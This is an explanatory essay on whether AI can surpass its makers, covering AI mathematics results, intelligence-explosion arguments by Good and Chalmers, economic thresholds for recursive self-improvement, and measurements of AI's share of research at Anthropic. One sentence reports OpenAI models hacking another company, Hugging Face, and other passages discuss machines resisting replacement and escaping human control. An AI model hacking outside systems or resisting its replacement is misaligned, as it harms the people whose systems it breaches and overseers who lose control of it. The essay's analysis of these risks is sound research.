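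The improvement depended on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks moves in the same proportions as the players it imitates, so it blunders as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, such a model cannot outperform the best of those players, because its average result is the average of theirs. Near a temperature of 0, the model almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to taking a vote among all the players.

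Voting helps because different people make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority of the three advisers is right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them. With 25 such advisers, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. Voting works even better in chess, since a good move needs only more votes than any other move, not a majority. If 30 per cent of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among ten worse ones, the best move wins with 30 per cent of the votes to 7 per cent for each of the others.

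Taking a majority vote doesn't help when the advisers share their errors. If all 25 learned from the same book and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, just like each of them. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each adviser has a 40 per cent chance of getting a trick question right, a majority of 25 independent advisers is right about 15 per cent of the time.

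This may explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays rather like a 1500 who makes random errors, but that a 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000 in this way. They found that the stronger group's moves varied less, at least in positions common enough to compare. They also found that lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little in most, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

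A vote also cannot produce a move that none of the advisers considers. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways an imitator can exceed its sources. The imitator can learn each subject from the people who know it best, like the machine with ten specialist teachers, and it can combine pieces of knowledge from different people. But the paper's framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, which AlphaGo Zero achieved.

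### Mathematics in 2026

Current language models learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so they could in principle surpass people through either. Research mathematics is a good test, because a new theorem is one that nobody has proved before.

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. This first big claim was false. According to Live in the Future (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions in the published literature.

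On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about another of his problems, which he posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the corners of a rhombus made of two unit equilateral triangles give five. Erdős conjectured that, for large n, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. This time Bloom signed the companion paper. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the result a milestone. The mathematician Daniel Litt said it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

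The later claims were larger and harder to assess. In September, OpenAI said its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with some part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. OpenAI said they can. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the company said the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours.

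The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, which suggests it made no notable progress on most of them. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but outside mathematicians had yet to assess the collection. In Engadget's *OpenAI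 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says the claim that single agents solved the problems from single prompts should be treated as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

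Three weeks later, OpenAI claimed three more results. One was a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around. Another disproved a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. This is the first half of another famous prize problem, and the second half, the mass gap, remains open.

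A committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof on 10 November. Its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. The theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. On the same day, it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

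Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that the proof settles even half of the prize problem. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish further properties of the theory, and says that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description, sits on the committee, so the committee is less likely to have misread it. Still, the disagreement shows that a valid Lean file may not prove everything in the press release.

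The safest conclusion is that AI has produced at least one important new result that specialists have checked and accepted, the one on unit distances, and probably several more. It is still unknown how many of the hundreds of other results are correct, new and important.

### Do the machines only recombine what people know?

A sceptic can accept all these proofs and still say that the models only combine what a vast number of mathematicians already knew. On this view, the models surpass every individual but add nothing to what humanity already knew.

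Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the tools in the unit-distance proof were not new, though their use on this problem appeared to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in the article that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, the physicist who wrote the official problem description with Jaffe, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He expects the mass gap to take much longer because there is no comparable work to build on. After looking through the released material, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*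 (2026) that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs.

The models may also have learned from unpublished work. Mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's coding tool for months, including with unpublished drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied accessing the mathematicians' private data but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of the tool had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that it did. Quanta Magazine reports that one mathematician in the field, Tristan Buckmaster, made his own announcement 12 hours before OpenAI's.

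But recombination can achieve more than the word suggests. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing tools, and finding the right combination is often the hard part. The unit-distance result is also hard to explain as a majority vote of human opinion. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. That belief was wrong, and a machine that merely followed majority opinion would have shared it.

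Witten's remark about the ten Balabans suggests a distinction between what humanity has not done and what it could not do. People had not produced the mathematical results, but they might have with more time, more mathematicians, or a different guess about which conjectures were true. Go is better evidence of something people could not do, since many people had studied the game for a very long time and AlphaGo Zero had none of their work to recombine.

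Whether Claim 1 is true also depends on who counts as the maker. OpenAI's model has probably surpassed the company's staff at proving theorems, but a sceptic can reasonably say it has not surpassed everyone whose work it learned from, taken together. The comparison with staff matters more for a company trying to keep control of its own system.

### One task, most tasks, and building AI

Go shows that a machine can surpass its makers at one task. Mathematics is a much broader skill, with many subfields and no fixed list of moves, but it is still very different from most of what people do. Machines have an advantage in mathematics, as in Go, because a computer can often check an answer. Mathematics also requires no experience of the physical world.

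Even within mathematics, the models seem to be better at finding proofs than at explaining them or crediting the people whose ideas they use. Hindustan Times describes many of the papers as almost impenetrable to human readers. The committee members who approved the Yang–Mills proof said they did "not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written version. According to Scientific American, people had to clean up the model's work on the unit-distance proof to make it convincing. Success in mathematics therefore does not show that a machine has surpassed its makers at most intellectual work, let alone at most tasks.

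It also doesn't show that a machine is better than its makers at building AI. Some of the skills overlap, since AI research involves a lot of mathematics and programming. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a single training run can take months, with no way to verify the result as Lean verifies a proof. AI systems already do part of this work under human direction, but nobody has yet shown that one can do the whole job better than the people who made it.

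## Will each generation build a better one?

Claim 2 requires a machine that is better than its makers at building AI, and it also requires each successor to be a better builder than the machine that built it. Whether one step makes the next easier depends on how much each machine improves on the last and how long the improvement takes. People often take the later steps for granted because they assume that whatever made the first step possible will make the next one easier.

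### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that once someone had designed a good enough machine, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to human extinction, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

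Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that everyone now quotes. It has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
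5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo points out that writers often leave out the proviso in step 5. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, ends the quotation just before it in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, as does the philosopher David Chalmers in his analysis of the argument. The omission matters because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would have to be willing to tell them.

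Step 3 is fairly secure, although Good's definition compares the machine with individual people rather than with the thousands who build a leading model. A company could make up the difference by running many copies of the machine.

Step 4 needs more support, because a machine that designs better machines than people can does not necessarily design machines better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) supplies the missing step. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it cannot be better than the best machine people can design, so any machine better than that is also better than the ultraintelligent machine. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as a more intelligent machine is always a better designer and a better machine is still possible.

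Even an endless series of improvements may add up to only a limited gain. Suppose the first successor is 10 points better than its maker on some measure of ability. The table shows the total gain if each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the same size, or 1.2 times as large.

| Generations | Each gain half the last | Every gain the same | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
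| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 259.6 |
| 20 | just under 20 | 200 | 1,866.9 |

Every machine in the table builds a better one. But if the gains keep halving, they never add up to 20 points. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, ten generations add about 260 points and the next ten add about 1,600. Good does not show which column describes AI, so his word "unquestionably" is unjustified.

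The table also leaves out time. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. The laws of physics would stop it, but perhaps not before the machines were far faster than people. Progress can also slow down even as the gains grow. If the first generation gains 10 points in one year, and each later one gains 1.2 times as much as the last but takes twice as long, the tenth gains 52 points in 512 years, or about a tenth of a point a year.

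### Chalmers' repair

Chalmers restates the argument as three premises so that critics can identify which premises they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

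Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the argument true by definition.

To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that people will build the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to build more intelligent systems. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at having children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a human brain in a computer isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning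 algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, which developers have extended many times. This doesn't guarantee that they can extend it past the human level at everything, especially where a model learns mainly from human examples.

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its maker could design. After n generations, the machines are at least 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the first maker. A hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

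The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. This answers the common objection that nothing can grow without limit, because the chain could stop after 49 generations, for example, and still have reached superintelligence by then.

But the thesis may fail much earlier. Chalmers himself gives the example of a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that allows only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle arising from the nature of intelligence.

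He replies that small differences in ability can have very large effects, and gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how much achievement increases with intelligence, because nobody knows by what percentage Turing was more intelligent than average, and he drew on the work of many other people. It also doesn't show whether someone who exceeded Turing by the same margin would have achieved as much again.

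Chalmers thinks the chain is more likely to stop for lack of motivation. People or the machines themselves might decide not to build the next one. Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. A machine would have less reason to object to a successor that kept its goals.

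### The threshold of one

Neither Good nor Chalmers had a way to measure how much further improvement AI systems would get from applying their improved abilities to AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed treating the dispute as one about the size of this return, with thinking as the investment.

Economists have since turned this into a threshold. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research in a year. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

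Suppose that the latest doubling of total effort took one year. The next one requires twice as much work, but the AI workforce has grown by a factor of 2ʳ in the meantime. So the next doubling takes

2 / 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ years.

If r is 2, the next doubling takes half a year and the one after that takes a quarter of a year, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes one year. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 1.4 years and the one after that takes 2 years. The threshold is 1 because at that value the workforce grows exactly as fast as the work.

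Progress can continue below the threshold. In this simple model, when r = 0.5, software efficiency rises by the same amount every year forever, so its percentage growth keeps shrinking. Each generation could therefore build a better successor without an intelligence explosion, and people would have much more time to react.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the available evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more cautious. They don't assume that software twice as efficient means twice as much research, so their condition for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips has three factors:

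return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The first is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. Using this index, they estimate the third factor at about 6.5. The second factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

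The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported about a fourfold gain from using AI. Spread over 16 points, this comes to 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high.

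This calculation is useful, but its inputs are too rough to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. The figure for software efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in pre-training alone. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. If that is right and research effort is still only tripling, the first factor is 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which is less than 9. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is probably still below the threshold, but that the productivity gain per point has been rising and could cross it soon.

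### Harder ideas and scarce chips

In most fields, researchers find the easy ideas first. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad draws heavily on such evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth.

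Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, but ideas can get harder to find without r falling below one. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If better chips had increased the research workforce in proportion, chip design would have accelerated rapidly, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Chips are unusually favourable, and many industries have had far lower returns. The example shows only that the objection depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

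Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether a gain is steady or exponential depends on the scale. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers concedes that his own argument has this problem, since it can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues use avoids the problem, because stretching the scale for capability would raise one factor and lower another, leaving their product the same.

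Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a fast chain. Suppose people spend eight days of a ten-day research project thinking and writing code, and two days waiting for an experiment to run. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take two days. Research would be five times faster, but greater intelligence could speed it up further only by shortening the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models.

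Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of limit to produce "growth spurts". AI might rapidly improve the parts of its own training that are easy to test, until the remaining parts slow further progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

One reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a test model takes half the computing power to train, they can run twice as many tests. Better researchers, human or artificial, may also need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully. But some evidence suggests that improvements in software have mostly helped very large models. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might find excellent ideas but be unable to benefit from them. Economists have tried to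 measure how far extra research labour can replace experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

More capable AI also brings in money to buy more chips. This loop could keep the chain going when software alone cannot, but it would be slow because it depends on factories, power stations and public consent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

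### Intelligence and its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea of a brain that designs better brains. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body and environment. A human brain that grew up without language, schools or other people would achieve very little, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually achieve exceptional things. In his view, most of what looks like individual intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so no single AI could build its successor, just as no single person could build a human-level AI. Instead, civilisation as a whole gradually improves itself.

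The behaviour of current models supports part of this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most attempts to let models improve themselves level off quickly. In one well-known method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but it stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback on which answers are correct, models often make their answers worse. Models can also get worse from one generation to the next if developers train them on the output of earlier ones. Even the most sophisticated self-improving systems rely on outside tests and on criteria that people have written.

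The paper compares this with von Neumann's threshold, below which machines can build only simpler machines. It suggests that a model may have to form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself before it can keep improving without help. That may be true of a program that rewrites itself, but a chain of successors probably doesn't require it. People have built AI without a complete description of their own brains. A machine could design a separate successor in the same way, by training it and testing the result.

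Chollet's objection mostly fails as an argument against the chain, because AI systems don't have to work alone. They can read the same books as people, use the same tools and laboratories, and work with the same colleagues. If civilisation is what improves itself, adding millions of capable AI researchers could speed up that improvement. Chollet is more convincing when he denies that thinking alone is enough. A machine can find a proof using only a computer, but it can't find out whether a drug works unless somebody takes it. AI research lies between these cases, since most of its experiments need only computers but may need an enormous number of them.

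### More than one scale

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby denied that intelligence is a single quantity that each generation could increase. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argued that any mental program that is good at one kind of problem is bad at other kinds. The human mind copes by combining many specialised programs, such as those for judging distances or reading faces. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding more transistors will not produce one.

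Later developments count against part of Tooby's view. Since 2015, developers have used broadly the same training method on ever larger networks to produce models that translate, write code and prove theorems. The models' uneven abilities still fit his picture to some extent. But even if he is right about specialised programs, a chain of successors remains possible. Tooby thought there was no limit to the new programs that could be built and combined, so each machine in the chain could add a few more.

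Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It involves two abilities, G and H. A system with more G, which might be skill at programming, can build systems with proportionately more G. H is an ability people care about for its own sake, such as skill at science or war. If a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, an explosion in G will eventually produce as much H as one likes.

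This removes the need for a single scale, but the link between G and H needs separate evidence for each ability. A machine might become extremely good at programming without getting better at judging people. Chalmers replies that a system without a given ability might still build one that has it. That is plausible for abilities a computer can test, but less so for those that take years of experience in the world.

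Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving AI software, from broad ones, useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so progress in mathematics and programming could accelerate while medicine, law and politics carried on at nearly their old speed. Such a chain would satisfy Claim 2, but it would threaten human control only if the improved abilities included some that a system needs to escape that control.

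### Several routes at once

AI could improve in several ways, although many of these objections assume only one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could keep making models larger, or discover a fundamentally different way of building them. Many AI systems could work together as a collective more capable than any of its members. AI could also improve AI, for example by writing better training code or by selecting or creating better data for the next model. The report describes this use of AI to improve data as plausibly already under way.

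A limit on one route would not necessarily block the others. If a single model stopped improving, a thousand copies with different tasks might still do better than one, as a company does better than its best employee. If people ran out of good text for training, models could learn from their own attempts at solving problems, as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. But a shortage of chips or electricity would affect several routes at once, because larger models, more copies and more experiments all need both.

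The first route doesn't require AI to take part in the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing power for the same money, investment in them grows 2.5-fold, and software becomes about three times as efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in effective computing power. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase should add about 15 points to the capabilities index. As long as these trends last, each year's models should improve on the last by a similar amount on that scale, without an intelligence explosion. This chain of models could still reach superintelligence, though people would have built much of it.

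### Levelling off or speeding up

The ideal test of whether a chain levels off or accelerates would be to keep a laboratory's staff and chips constant for several years and time each doubling of its software's efficiency. If the doublings took 12, 9 and 7 months, the chain would be accelerating through its own improvements. If they took 12, 16 and 21 months, it would be slowing down. No leading company will run this experiment, because its rivals would overtake it.

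Outsiders therefore have to estimate and subtract the progress that comes from added people, chips and money. Otherwise, a company that triples its budget every year can look as though its machines are improving themselves. A rising number of capability points a year is weak evidence of an explosion if spending is rising faster. Shorter doubling times on a flat budget would be much stronger evidence, particularly if they continued after AI had finished improving the parts of training that are easiest to test.

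A few years of rapid progress would not show whether it will continue, either. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The early part of such a curve looks almost the same as growth without a limit. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 with the same initial growth rate but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years, the first is 32 and the second is about 31. After ten years, they are 1,024 and about 506.

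Signs of a ceiling might appear earlier. If researchers were spending more and more of their time waiting for experiments, or if each new model were adding less to their productivity than the last, we would expect the chain to level off. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on spending on running AI researchers.

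## How much of its own successor does AI build today?

AI now writes most of the code for new AI models and runs a growing share of the experiments, while people still decide what to work on. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published figures about its own work and let outsiders inspect some of its data. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). A longer list shows more clearly who does what in late 2026, at least at a company like Anthropic.

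| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | Mostly people, though AI can propose experiments once somebody has set the goal |
| Writing code | Mostly AI, while people set the goals and review the code with AI's help |
| Running experiments | AI and people together, with AI strongest where somebody has specified the experiment well |
| Judging results | AI and people together, but people decide which results to trust |
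| Supplying chips and electricity | People, in chip factories, power companies and building firms |
| Deciding to train and release a model | People |

The last two rows are the least controversial. AI may help design chips or plan data centres, but people build them and approve the spending. People also decide when to stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The first four rows are harder to fill in because the answers depend on how one measures the work.

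### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The 80 per cent figure is probably too low as a count of lines. Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had typed the other 20 per cent themselves, they would have typed 1.6 times as much as in 2024. That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

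But Claude's share of the lines doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer may spend a week finding a bug and then fix it by changing one line. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises its share of the code without replacing any work people were doing. In April 2026, for example, it made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

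Reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck, so Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change for bugs before it goes in. When the company tried this on its old code, it found that the checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website.

### Experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

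Claude is very good at this, and it is a real part of AI research. It is also a nearly ideal task for a machine because the model, like Ashby's chess player, has an easy and reliable test of success, here a clock and a set of checks. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training. A company that has spent years tuning its training code has much less waste to remove.

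Choosing the next experiment is harder to test, because there is usually no automatic check. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, then compared each model's step with the researcher's. It rated the model's step better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

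This does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because the staff deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, since both models faced the same moments, but it still relies on a Claude model as the judge.

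Anthropic has also let agents design every experiment in an AI safety project, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in "exercising judgement in choosing goals".

### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's overall research and development AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from the research institute Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.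 At AL5, it would identify a problem, then plan, develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

These figures are less precise than they look. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the index could rise if staff merely changed how they described Claude's part in a project. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method for other companies to follow. A large rise in six months is probably real, but a difference between 20 and 30 per cent could result from how the ratings were made.

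Leading a quarter of the work would not necessarily speed it up by much, either. Suppose the index measured working time and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly. The other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the company would get through its work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Claude's help with the other tasks would increase that figure, while the time people spent supervising would reduce it.

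### The part left to people

The share of engineering that AI performs is a poor guide to the share of research it could do alone. Even a system that wrote every line of code would still be an assistant if people had to choose the goals. Anthropic raises this objection to its own evidence, since the work people still do may be the part that matters most.

Anthropic replies that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Each researcher could therefore direct far more work, even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it is not evidence that AI could build a successor alone, because somebody would still have to notice when an approach was a dead end. Anthropic admits it is unclear whether today's training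 methods can produce that judgement.

OpenAI also wants AI to do research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. This is a target, so it is little evidence of how much of the work OpenAI's models do today.

### Is AI making development faster?

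We can avoid dividing up the work by asking how much faster models improve now that AI helps build them. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times at the time, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

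Anthropic may have been less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

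The fullest outside estimate comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including test results and records of computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

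The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two more of METR's own caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison.

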